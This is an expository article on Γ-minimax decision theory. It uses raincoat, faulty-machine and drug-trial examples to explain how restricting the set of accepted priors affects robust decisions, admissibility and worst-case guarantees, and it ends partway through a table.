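# Restricting the prior to a set the modeller accepts, and what it does to robust decisions

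## Priors, risk and the set of priors a modeller accepts

Γ-minimax (read "gamma-minimax") is a method in statistics and decision theory for people who have some idea how likely the possibilities are but cannot settle on exact probabilities. The decision maker collects every probability distribution that seems acceptable and picks the plan whose worst average loss over those distributions is lowest. In *Γ-Minimax*, Vidakovic (2000) places the method between the older approaches of Bayesian decision making, which needs a single distribution, and minimax, which uses no prior information.

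### A raincoat and a forecast

A walker must decide whether to carry a heavy raincoat. The state θ is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, here whether it will rain. The data Y is a radio forecast the walker hears before leaving. Suppose the forecast is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. The loss L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is in state θ. Suppose the loss is 2 for carrying the coat in any weather, 10 for getting soaked without it, and 0 for a dry walk without it.

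A decision rule, δ, gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for every forecast the walker might hear. Its risk is the expected loss in one given state, averaged over the data:

R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(Y))], with Y drawn as it would be in state θ.

Under the rule "carry the coat only if the forecast is for rain", the risk on a dry day is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, because the forecast wrongly announces rain one time in five. On a rainy day the risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

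No rule here has the lowest risk in both states, so the walker needs some way to weigh dry days against wet ones. A prior, π, does this: it is a probability distribution over the states, held before the data come in. The Bayes risk of a rule averages its risk by the prior:

r(π, δ) = Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ), summed over the states (an integral if they form a continuum).

With two states the prior comes down to one number, the probability p of rain. These are the figures for the four rules that involve no lottery:

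| Rule | Risk if dry | Risk if rainy | Bayes risk at p = 0.2 | Largest Bayes risk, p from 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry the coat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Follow the forecast | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 1.6 | 8.4 | 2.96 | 3.64 |

The Bayes rule for a prior is the rule with the lowest Bayes risk under that prior. For the walker, following the forecast is the Bayes rule at p = 0.2 and at any other p between about 0.06 and 0.5.

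The minimax rule does not use a prior and has the lowest worst-case risk over the states. In this example, the rule is to always carry the coat. Randomizing between actions cannot lower the worst-case risk, because every action has a loss of at least 2 on a rainy day.

Minimax regret applies the same worst-case test to regret, which is a rule's loss minus the lowest loss possible for someone who knew the state. That person would lose 2 on a rainy day and nothing on a dry one. Always carrying the coat has a regret of 2 on dry days, and following the forecast has a regret of 1.6 on rainy days. The walker can lower the worst-case regret with a lottery, always carrying the coat after a forecast of rain and carrying it with probability 3/8 after a dry forecast. The regret is then 1 in both states.

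The Γ-minimax rule needs a set of priors, Γ, that the modeller accepts as possible. It solves

minimise over δ the maximum over π in Γ of r(π, δ).

Suppose the walker thinks it rains here on between one and three days in ten. Following the forecast then minimises the worst-case Bayes risk, and this minimum, the guaranteed value, is 1.36. The worst case occurs at p = 0.3, the least favourable prior in the set. No other rule has a lower Bayes risk at p = 0.3, so no other rule can have a lower worst case over the set.

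Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the two older methods are the extreme cases of this formula. If Γ holds one prior, there is only one Bayes risk to consider, so the Γ-minimax rule is the Bayes rule. If Γ holds every prior, the formula gives minimax. A Bayes risk is a weighted average of the risks in the separate states, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and the prior that puts all its weight on the worst state attains that largest risk. By the same argument, Γ-minimax regret becomes minimax regret when Γ holds every prior. With one prior, the loss and regret versions agree because the loss of the fully informed person is a constant. With several priors, that constant changes from prior to prior, so the two versions can recommend different rules.

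The analysis so far judges whole rules before the data arrive. A modeller can instead wait for the data, update every prior in Γ by Bayes' theorem, and choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the updated set. After a dry forecast, the walker's range for the chance of rain shrinks to between 3% and 10%, so the expected loss from leaving the coat at home is at most 0.97. After a forecast of rain, the range is 31% to 63%, and the expected loss is at least 3.1. Following the forecast is therefore the best choice under both approaches, though Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, note that the two need not agree in general. Lim and Park observe that when every prior is allowed and the data are possible in every state, updating returns the set of all priors, so the decision maker learns nothing.

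### Why a modeller leaves priors out

In this problem, a walker who follows the minimax rule carries the coat whatever the forecast. This makes sense only for someone who thinks rain is at least as likely as not. More generally, under mild conditions a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for a least favourable prior, so whoever adopts it acts as if that prior were true. A walker in a place where it rains one day in five is confident that this prior is false. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann raised this difficulty in 1952 and proposed that someone who mostly trusts one prior should cap the worst-case risk.

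A single exact prior has the opposite fault of implying more knowledge than most people have. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a couple, John and Lisa, who are both 70, smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. Estimates from five online calculators, published by bodies such as the Mayo Clinic and the American Heart Association, range from 25% to 53% for John's chance of developing heart disease within ten years and from 11% to 27% for Lisa's. The couple has no basis for deciding how much weight each calculator should get in an average. Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954, the best-known argument for having a prior, may persuade John that he should have a probability, but they don't determine which one. The range from 25% to 53% reflects what he knows, and it still excludes values such as 2% and 95%.

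Γ can also represent disagreement within a group. If a committee's members have different priors, Γ can include all of them, and the guaranteed value then caps the expected loss under each member's prior. Adding every weighted average of those priors does not change this cap, because a rule's Bayes risk under an average of priors is the same average of its Bayes risks under the individual priors.

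Giacomini and colleagues also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that a set of priors is easier to elicit than a single one. The walker can defend "between one day in ten and three in ten" far more easily than a choice of 0.2 over 0.23. The endpoints 0.1 and 0.3 are exact numbers too, but the decision depends less on them. No rule in the raincoat problem does better on rainy days than on dry ones, so the worst accepted prior is always the one with the most rain, and the lower end of the range has no effect. The upper end could move anywhere between 0.06 and 0.5 without changing the recommended rule, though the guaranteed value rises by 0.32 for every 0.1 increase in the upper end.

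### Where the idea came from

Gilboa and Marinacci find a trace of the idea of using a set of priors in Pascal's wager, published in 1670. Pascal argued that a pious life is the better bet for any positive probability that God exists, however small, so he did not need an exact figure. The modern theory starts with Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) defined the risk function and treated Bayes and minimax solutions within one framework. Herbert Robbins (1951), Leonid Hurwicz (1951) and Good (1952) soon proposed approaches between the two, and Hurwicz wrote of a "generalized Bayes-minimax principle". James Berger made the case for what he called the robust Bayesian viewpoint in a 1984 essay and a 1985 textbook.

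Economists reached the same criterion by starting from the choices people make. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A. No single prior fits these preferences, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies a probability of one half for each, which would make a bet on urn B as good as a bet on urn A. A set of priors can fit them. If the share of red in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of 30%, compared with 50% for urn A.

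The two economists then asked which general principles of preference amount to this behaviour. Their objects of choice are acts, which assign to each state a lottery over outcomes, and they impose six axioms:

- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: if the person prefers f to g, that preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with an act h whose lottery is the same in every state.
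- Continuity: if f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The new axioms are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. The classical independence axiom allows h to be any act, and Ellsberg's urns show the problem with this. Betting on red in urn B is as good as betting on black, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge. Classical independence requires the person to value the mixture no more than either bet alone, but uncertainty aversion allows them to strictly prefer it.

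The theorem is that the first five axioms hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of priors such that the person weakly prefers f to g if and only if

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The sixth axiom makes C unique. The proof first assigns each act a number, the utility of a sure lottery that the person finds equally good. For each act, it then finds a prior under which that act's expected utility equals its number and every other act's expected utility is at least its own number. C is built from these priors. With losses in place of utilities, the resulting rule is the loss form of Γ-minimax; the theorem does not cover regret. The axioms do not determine how large C should be. C contains a single prior exactly when the classical independence axiom holds in full.

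### The charge of pessimism

Gilboa and Marinacci grant that judging an act only by the worst prior in the set can look "almost paranoid", as if nature chose the probabilities to hurt the decision maker. They reply that the set C in the theorem is derived from a person's choices, so it reflects both information and taste. A small set may belong to someone who knows a great deal or to someone who is not bothered by ignorance. For example, a person who bets on a coin as if heads had probability one half may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind. Likewise, someone whose evidence allows a wide range of probabilities can take the worst case over a narrower range, and the more cautious they are, the less they narrow it.

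This answer works well for an economist describing behaviour, but less well for a statistician who draws Γ straight from the evidence. The set then contains only information, and judging acts by its worst member adds an attitude that the evidence does not supply. Gilboa and Marinacci accept that the rule is extreme in this case, and survey milder ones. One scores each act by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities over the set. Another, the smooth model, places a second-order prior μ over the priors and averages φ(E_P[u(f)]) by μ, where a concave φ expresses dislike of ambiguity. As φ approaches a straight line, the smooth model becomes ordinary Bayesian choice, and as the curvature of φ grows without limit, it approaches the worst-case rule. But a modeller who could not name one prior would find it hard to specify a distribution over priors.

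Worst-case choice also has a defence that does not depend on temperament. Truman Bewley proposed that a person should rank one act above another only when every prior in the set agrees, which is hard to dispute but leaves many pairs of acts unranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives axioms under which one set of priors supports both this unanimous ranking and the worst-case ranking. Worst-case choice then settles the comparisons that unanimity leaves open. How pessimistic it is depends on the set. The walker's worst case is a climate with rain on three days in ten, which the walker had already accepted as possible.

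### Ways to draw the set

Giacomini and colleagues survey the constructions in common use, most of which fall under five heads.

- Bounds on a probability: the modeller names a lowest and a highest probability for an event, or for every event, and accepts each prior that stays within them.
- Shape: the set contains only priors of a certain form, for instance those with a single peak, or with a single peak and symmetric sides.
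- Closeness to a favoured prior π₀: the ε-contamination set consists of all mixtures (1−ε)π₀ + εq, where ε is the weight of doubt and q is any prior from a stated class. An alternative admits every prior whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is at most a chosen number λ.
- Fixed averages: every accepted prior must have a given mean, or give the same value to some other average, and is otherwise free. When there are several unknowns, a modeller may instead fix the prior of each one separately and leave open how they depend on one another.
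- A prior only for what data can reveal: a poll can show how many of the people who answer it say yes, but no number of answers reveals the views of those who refuse. The modeller puts one prior on the quantity that the poll can measure and accepts every prior on the rest that is compatible with it.

The last construction suits problems in which even unlimited data leave a range of possible values, called the identified set. A single prior would also give an answer, but Giacomini and colleagues show that in large samples the prior alone determines where in that range the answer falls, so more data would not correct it.

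## A machine that may be faulty

In the raincoat problem only the rainy end of the range mattered, because no rule did better in rain than in dry weather. The effect of a restriction is easier to see when each mistake has its own loss, as in this problem, which is small enough to solve by hand. An operator must decide whether to run a machine that is either sound or faulty. Running it gives a loss of 0 if it is sound and 10 if it is faulty. Stopping it gives a loss of 4 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. The operator can first test the machine, and the test is right 80% of the time in either state.

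### The solution with every prior allowed

Write p for the prior probability of a fault. The four rules that involve no lottery have these risks:

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Follow the test | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 + 1.2p |
| Always stop | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4p |
| Do the opposite of the test | 3.2 | 8 | 3.2 + 4.8p |

An operator who follows the test stops one sound machine in five, which costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, and runs one faulty machine in five, which costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Doing the opposite of the test costs more on average whether the machine is sound or faulty, so it is inadmissible.

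Each of the other three rules is best for some values of p. Running has the lowest Bayes risk when 10p < 0.8 + 1.2p, which holds when p is below 1/11 (about 9%). Following the test is best from there up to p = 8/13 (about 62%), and stopping is best above that.

We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk for a sound machine on the horizontal axis and its risk for a faulty one on the vertical axis. Lotteries over the four rules fill the area between the four points. The admissible rules lie along the lower left border, which has two edges that meet at "follow the test". On the edge that leads to "always run", the operator runs every machine that passes the test and stops some of those that fail. On the edge that leads to "always stop", the operator stops every machine that fails and some of those that pass.

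The minimax rule is the point on this border where the two risks are equal. If the operator follows the test with probability w and otherwise stops the machine, the risk is 4 − 3.2w for a sound machine and 2w for a faulty one. These are equal at w = 10/13, where both are 20/13, or about 1.54. The least favourable prior is p = 8/13, where the best rule has a Bayes risk of 20/13. At every other p, the best rule has a lower Bayes risk.

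At p = 8/13, following the test, stopping, and every lottery between the two have the same Bayes risk. The least favourable prior therefore narrows the search to these rules, but the operator still has to find the lottery whose risk is the same whether or not the machine is faulty. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more extreme case, in which someone guesses a yes-or-no outcome and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Every way of guessing is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, which is fifty-fifty, but only a fair coin toss minimises the worst-case expected loss.

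### Three ranges for the chance of a fault

Now suppose the operator accepts only some values of p.

| Accepted range of p | Γ-minimax rule | Guaranteed value | Least favourable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Follow the test with probability 10/13, otherwise stop | 1.54 | 8/13 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | The same lottery | 1.54 | 8/13 |
| 0.02 to 0.30 | Follow the test | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Always run | 0.5 | 0.05 |

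All four rows come from one curve. For each p, let H(p) be the lowest Bayes risk that any rule can achieve:

H(p) = min(10p, 0.8 + 1.2p, 4 − 4p).

The curve rises steeply until p = 1/11, then gently until p = 8/13, and then falls. Its maximum within the accepted range is the guaranteed value. For the range 0.02 to 0.30, the maximum is at p = 0.30, where H = 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16. Following the test has a Bayes risk of at most 1.16 throughout this range, and no rule has a lower risk at p = 0.30.

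The range from 0.3 to 0.7 excludes more than half of all possible values of p, but it changes neither the rule nor the guaranteed value, because it still contains the least favourable prior, 8/13. The minimax lottery has a risk of 20/13 in both states, so its Bayes risk is 20/13 whatever p is. Grünwald and Dawid call a rule whose Bayes risk is constant over the accepted set an equaliser rule. An operator who could rule out only the values above 0.6 would instead follow the test, with a guaranteed value of 1.52. Restricting the prior changes the guarantee only if it removes the least favourable prior, regardless of how many others it removes.

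These calculations evaluate the whole rule before the test. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) uses this approach as the benchmark because it keeps the modeller's set of priors and statistical model unchanged. The after-data criterion can give a different answer even here. With p between 0.02 and 0.30, an operator who saw a failed test, updated every prior and then took the worst case would run the machine with probability 2/7.

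### Treating accepted priors as states

A rule's Bayes risk is linear in p, so its largest value over a range is at one of the two ends. If one rule is at least as good as another at both ends, it is at least as good everywhere in between. We can therefore compare rules by their Bayes risks at the two end priors, just as we compared them before by their risks in the two states.

| Rule | p = 0.02 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.70 |
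|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0.2 | 3 | 7 |
| Follow the test | 0.824 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Always stop | 3.92 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Following the test beats always stopping at both ends of the range from 0.02 to 0.30. Always stopping is therefore not admissible over this set, although it is admissible in the ordinary sense because nothing beats it when the machine is faulty. The same comparison eliminates every lottery that gives some weight to always stopping, along with every rule that sometimes stops a machine that has passed the test. This leaves always running, following the test, and the lotteries between them. Over the range from 0.3 to 0.7, always running is eliminated instead, although the Γ-minimax rule stays the same. Over the range from 0.01 to 0.05, always running is the only rule left.

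The same step works for any convex set of priors with finitely many extreme priors, meaning those that are not averages of other priors in the set. The modeller can treat these extreme priors, π₁ to πₖ, as k new states and r(πⱼ, δ) as the risk of rule δ in the j-th state. This is an ordinary decision problem, so theorems about states also apply to accepted priors.

The most useful of these is the complete class theorem, which goes back to Wald. With finitely many states, finite risks and some technical conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, prove it geometrically:

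1. List each rule's risks in the k states as a vector. Because the decision maker may use lotteries, the vectors form a convex set.
2. Add every vector that is worse than an attainable one. The enlarged set is convex and closed.
3. An admissible rule lies on the boundary of this set. If it lay inside, some other rule would have lower risk in all the states at once.
4. A flat surface therefore touches the set at that point, with the whole set on one side of it.
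5. The direction perpendicular to this surface has no negative components, because raising any one risk never leads out of the enlarged set.
6. Scaled to add up to 1, the components form a prior, and the rule has the lowest Bayes risk under it.

When the states are the extreme priors, the last step gives a weight wⱼ for each πⱼ, and the rule minimises Σ wⱼ r(πⱼ, δ). This sum is the Bayes risk under the single prior Σ wⱼπⱼ, which belongs to Γ because Γ is convex. So every rule that is admissible over the set is a Bayes rule for some prior in the set. The machine example is consistent with this result. The range from 0.02 to 0.30 contains 1/11, where running the machine and following the test tie, but not 8/13, where stopping first becomes worth considering.

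The converse can fail without a further condition. A Bayes rule for an average that gives positive weight to every extreme prior is admissible over the set, because a rule that did better under one of them and no worse under the others would have a lower average loss. Suppose instead that p lies between 0.02 and 1/11, and take the Bayes rule at p = 1/11 alone. Following the test is such a rule, and it is Γ-minimax, with a worst-case expected loss of 10/11. Always running has the same worst case, but its expected loss at p = 0.02 is 0.2, compared with 0.824 for following the test. An operator who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer always running, so admissibility over the set is worth checking separately.

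Many sets have infinitely many extreme priors. A version of the theorem in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) covers infinite collections of states if the collection is compact, every rule's risk varies continuously across it, and the set of attainable risk functions is closed from below. The Bayes rules then form an essentially complete class, so for any rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. To apply the theorem to a restricted set, the modeller checks these conditions with Γ in place of the states.

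Lotteries are essential to all of this. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of them show the problem:

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Bet 5 has the highest worst-case expected gain of the six bets, but it is not the best bet at any probability of heads. A lottery that chooses bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, more than bet 5 gives in either case. If the bettor may use lotteries, the highest worst-case expected gain rises to 2.4, and bet 5 is no longer the worst-case choice. The new worst-case choice is a Bayes choice for an accepted prior, a 0.4 chance of heads.

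The general result behind this is the Wald–Pearce lemma, which *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) presents for problems with finitely many actions. An action is never a best response to any belief exactly when some lottery strictly dominates it. Surprisingly, if each belief makes some alternative better than the action, even if the alternative differs from belief to belief, then a single lottery is better under every belief. Applied to the extreme priors, the lemma means that if a rule is not Bayes for any accepted prior, a single lottery does better than the rule under all of them.

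Troffaes also observes that the list of decisions that are best for some accepted prior never gets longer as the set shrinks. A worst-case criterion usually selects a single decision however large the set is, and that decision can change as the set shrinks. From the full list, the operator can see how much of the choice comes from the accepted priors and how much from guarding against the worst of them.

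### When the worst case comes down to one prior

In each range above, the Γ-minimax rule was also a Bayes rule for a single accepted p. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Grünwald and Dawid set it up as a game in which Nature picks a prior from Γ, the decision maker picks a rule, and the decision maker pays the Bayes risk. There are two values to compare:

lower value = maximum over π in Γ of the minimum over δ of r(π, δ)

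upper value = minimum over δ of the maximum over π in Γ of r(π, δ)

The upper value is the guaranteed value. The lower value is the expected loss if the decision maker learns Nature's choice before acting, so it is never larger. Grünwald and Dawid prove that the two are equal if there are finitely many states, the loss is bounded, the decision maker may use lotteries, and Γ is closed and convex. A prior in Γ then attains this common value. If the set of attainable risk vectors is also closed, as it always is when there are finitely many rules to mix, a Γ-minimax rule δ* exists and is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior π*.

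In such a pair, called a saddle point, no rule has a lower Bayes risk than δ* under π*, and no prior in Γ gives δ* a higher Bayes risk than π* does. These two conditions make a proposed solution easy to check. For the range from 0.02 to 0.30, the proposal is p = 0.30 and "follow the test". At p = 0.30, following the test has a Bayes risk of 1.16, compared with 3 and 2.8 for the alternatives. Its Bayes risk rises with p, so 0.30 is its worst case. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) uses a common short form of the result, that the Γ-minimax rule "coincides with" the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior. This is exact when the Bayes rule is unique. When there are ties, as at p = 8/13, the Γ-minimax rule is only one of several Bayes rules.

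The machine also shows why the conditions are needed. Suppose two engineers advise the operator, one certain that p is 0.3 and the other that it is 0.7. If Γ contains only these two priors, it is not convex. An operator who knew which engineer was right would pay at most 1.2, but the guaranteed value is still 1.54. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) closes this gap by adding all the weighted averages of the priors in the set. The least favourable prior then puts weight 11/52 on 0.3 and 41/52 on 0.7, which gives p = 8/13. Adding the averages leaves the advice unchanged, as it did for the committee, but the operator now acts as if p were 8/13, which neither engineer believes.

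Without lotteries, the operator's best rule for the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is to follow the test, with a worst case of 1.64 instead of 1.54. The finite minimax theorem in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) also fails without lotteries. It matters less if the set of priors is not closed. If the operator accepts every p from 0.02 up to but not including 0.30, the rule and the guaranteed value are unchanged, but the worst-case prior, 0.30, is outside the set.

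With infinitely many states, the theorem can fail even with lotteries. Suppose Nature and the decision maker each pick a whole number, and the decision maker loses 1 if Nature's number is larger. For any prior, a large enough choice makes the expected loss as small as one likes, so the lower value is 0. But for any choice or lottery over choices, Nature can pick a number that is almost certain to be larger, so the upper value is 1.

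Restricting the prior can close the gap between the lower and upper values. If the modeller accepts only priors under which Nature's number averages at most 10, the chance that it exceeds a million is at most one in 100,000. Both values are then 0, although no single choice attains it. The restriction works because it makes the set of priors tight, meaning that one bounded region holds nearly all the probability under every accepted prior. Grünwald and Dawid prove that tight sets have equal lower and upper values if they are also convex and closed in a suitable sense, and if each action's loss is bounded above and never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of states. Hable (2007), in *Data-Based Decisions under Imprecise Probability and Least Favorable Models*, gets the compactness that such proofs need by instead allowing probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many events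 but not necessarily over infinitely many.

Removing priors from Γ can only lower each rule's worst case or leave it unchanged, so the guaranteed value, which is the lowest of these worst cases, cannot rise. Under the conditions of the minimax theorem, the value stays the same exactly when the smaller set still contains a prior that was least favourable in the larger one. A smaller set does not necessarily lower the actual cost, which depends on the true p and the chosen rule.

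### A Γ-minimax rule that is inadmissible

Giacomini and colleagues list guaranteed admissibility as an advantage of the before-data criterion because the Γ-minimax rule is Bayes for a least favourable prior. The guarantee needs qualifying, because a Bayes rule can perform badly in a state to which its prior gives no probability.

Suppose the machine could also be miswired. In that state the test shows an error code, which it never does otherwise, and running the machine costs 100 while stopping it costs nothing. The operator considers miswiring impossible, so every accepted prior gives it probability zero, and accepts values from 0.02 to 0.30 for the chance of an ordinary fault. Compare two rules that both follow the test when it gives a normal result:

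| Response to an error code | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Risk if miswired | Largest Bayes risk over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | 1.16 |
| Stop | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 1.16 |

Both rules are Γ-minimax. The rule that runs the machine after an error code is inadmissible, because the other does equally well in two states and better in the third. It is still admissible over the set, because the two rules have the same expected loss under every accepted prior.

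With finitely many states, Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a Bayes rule with finite Bayes risk is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability. A rule that dominated it would have lower risk in some state, and because that state has positive probability, it would also have a lower Bayes risk, which is impossible. With infinitely many states, a reasonable prior can give a single state probability zero. For a compact set of states, they therefore assume that the prior gives every neighbourhood positive probability and that each rule's risk varies continuously with the state.

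A modeller can avoid the problem by requiring every accepted prior to give each state some minimum probability. If miswiring has a probability of at least one in 10,000, running after an error code adds at least 0.01 to the Bayes risk, and the inadmissible rule is no longer Γ-minimax. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the set and discard any Γ-minimax rule that another rule dominates.

### When the true prior is outside the set

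The operator who accepted values of p from 0.01 to 0.05 always runs the machine and expects to lose at most 0.5 on average. If p is actually 0.3, the average loss is 3, whereas following the test would have reduced it to 1.16.

How far the guarantee can fail depends on how far the true prior is from the set and on the rule. The usual measure of distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. With two states it is just the difference between the two values of p. If the true prior π′ is within total variation τ of some accepted prior π, then for any rule δ

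r(π′, δ) ≤ r(π, δ) + τ × (largest risk of δ − smallest risk of δ).

This follows because changing π into π′ moves a total probability of τ between states, and each unit moved raises the average risk by at most the gap between the rule's risks in its best and worst states. For a Γ-minimax rule, r(π, δ) is at most the guaranteed value, so the average risk under π′ exceeds that value by at most τ times the gap. For the operator who always runs the machine, the bound is 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.0, exactly the loss that occurs.

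The spread therefore measures how much a rule depends on the set being right. It is 10 for always running, 4 for always stopping, 1.2 for following the test, and 0 for the minimax lottery. If an operator follows the test believing that p is at most 0.30, and p is actually 0.5, the loss is 1.16 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.40. Switching from following the test to always running lowers the loss at p = 0.05 from 0.86 to 0.5, but increases the spread more than eightfold. Always running is better than following the test only when p is below 1/11, so an operator who chooses it needs to be sure that p does not exceed the upper limit of 0.05 by more than about 0.04.

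*Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) gives the same kind of linear bound for the expectation of any bounded utility. The bound is useless if the risk has no upper limit, because moving an arbitrarily small probability to a bad enough state can then raise the expected risk by any amount. Errors can also build up over a sequence of decisions. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a guess about the rewards from its current beliefs and takes the best action under that guess. Over H rounds, starting from a wrong prior lowers the expected total reward by at most 2H²τB, where B caps the difference in average reward between any two actions, so the guarantee weakens with the square of the number of rounds.

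Operations researchers face the same difficulty in distributionally robust optimisation, their name for worst-case choice over a set of distributions. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020) starts from the problem that a solution may perform poorly when the true distribution falls outside the chosen set. One response is robust satisficing, the subject of *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024). The decision maker sets an acceptable loss under a reference distribution, then looks for the rule whose excess over that loss grows most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the reference.

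If the operator takes p = 0.05 as the reference and 0.68 as the acceptable cost, they run every machine that passes the test and stop half of those that fail. The cost rises by 0.056 for each percentage point increase in p, from 0.68 at p = 0.05 to 2.08 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, following the test costs 1.16 and always running costs 3. This approach does not sharply separate accepted priors from excluded ones, but the operator still has to choose a reference and an acceptable cost.

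The test's accuracy may be as uncertain as p. Hable's version of the criterion takes the worst case over a set of priors and, for each state, over a set of distributions for the data. Suppose the test is right somewhere between 70% and 90% of the time in each state. The operator can turn any test in this range into one that is right exactly 70% of the time by deliberately misreading some results at random. The 70% test is therefore least favourable whatever the losses are, and the operator can solve the problem as if it were the true one. With p from 0.02 to 0.30, the answer is still to follow the test, and the guaranteed value rises from 1.16 to 1.74. Hable shows that a least favourable model of this kind need not exist, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist. Without such a model, the direct calculation is often too large to carry out.

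Even when the set is right, the guarantee limits only the average risk over the prior, not the risk in each state. Following the test has a guaranteed value of 1.16 for p up to 0.30, but its risk is 2 if the machine is faulty. Always running has a guaranteed value of 0.5 for p up to 0.05, but it loses 10 if the machine is faulty. For a factory with thousands of machines, of which 1% to 5% are faulty, the average is what matters, and always running loses at most 0.5 per machine on average. Someone who owns one machine and could not absorb a loss of 10 needs a different safeguard, such as a cap on the risk in the worst state.

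## A drug trial where allowing every prior picks the worse treatment

Allowing every prior made the operator stop some machines that had passed the test, which is cautious but easy to defend. In a drug trial, allowing every prior can lead a doctor to choose a drug that worked for 55% of patients over one that worked for 99%.

### A rule that counts points

A doctor must choose one of two treatments for future patients, each of whom will either recover or not. The state is the pair of success rates, μ₀ for treatment 0 and μ₁ for treatment 1. The data come from a trial of N patients in which a fair coin decides each patient's treatment. N₀ patients get treatment 0 and N₁ get treatment 1, and the shares who recover are ȳ₀ and ȳ₁.

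Regret here is the gap between the two success rates multiplied by the probability that the trial leads the doctor to the worse treatment. If the gap is 0.10 and the doctor errs 3% of the time, the regret is 0.003, or three lost recoveries per 1,000 future patients. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived the rule that minimises the largest regret over all states. It depends on the index

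I = N₁(ȳ₁ − ½) − N₀(ȳ₀ − ½).

The doctor chooses treatment 1 if the index is positive and treatment 0 if it is negative, and tosses a coin if it is zero. This rule is also the Γ-minimax regret rule when Γ contains every prior.

An earlier paper, Stoye (2007), *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, shows that the rule amounts to counting points. Each recovery is a point for the treatment the patient received, and each failure is a point for the other treatment. The rule picks the treatment with more points. When exactly half the patients get each treatment, that is the treatment with the higher share of recoveries.

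The rule works because a coin assigns the treatments. Each patient gives treatment 1 a point with probability

½μ₁ + ½(1 − μ₀) = ½ + ½(μ₁ − μ₀),

so the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between the success rates, whatever their level. If the gap is small, a mistake is likely but cheap. If it is large, a mistake is expensive but rare. Regret is therefore highest at a gap in between, which Lim and Park calculate as about 0.023 for a trial of 1,100 patients. At that gap the doctor picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time, for a regret of about 0.005, or one lost recovery per 200 future patients.

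Stoye's least favourable prior gives probability one half to each of two states. In one, treatment 1 succeeds about 51.1% of the time and treatment 0 about 48.9%; in the other, the rates are swapped. Each point for a treatment multiplies the odds that it is the better one by about 1.05, so the Bayes rule is to choose the treatment with more points. No other state gives this rule higher regret, so the rule and the prior form a saddle point.

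The guarantee improves only with every second patient. After an odd number of patients, one treatment must be ahead, and the next patient can extend its lead or produce a tie but cannot put the other treatment ahead.

### 550 recoveries in 1,000 against 99 in 100

Stoye's 2009 paper ends with an example in which the rule goes badly wrong:

| | Patients | Recoveries | Failures | Points for treatment 0 | Points for treatment 1 |
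|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 550 | 450 |
| Treatment 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
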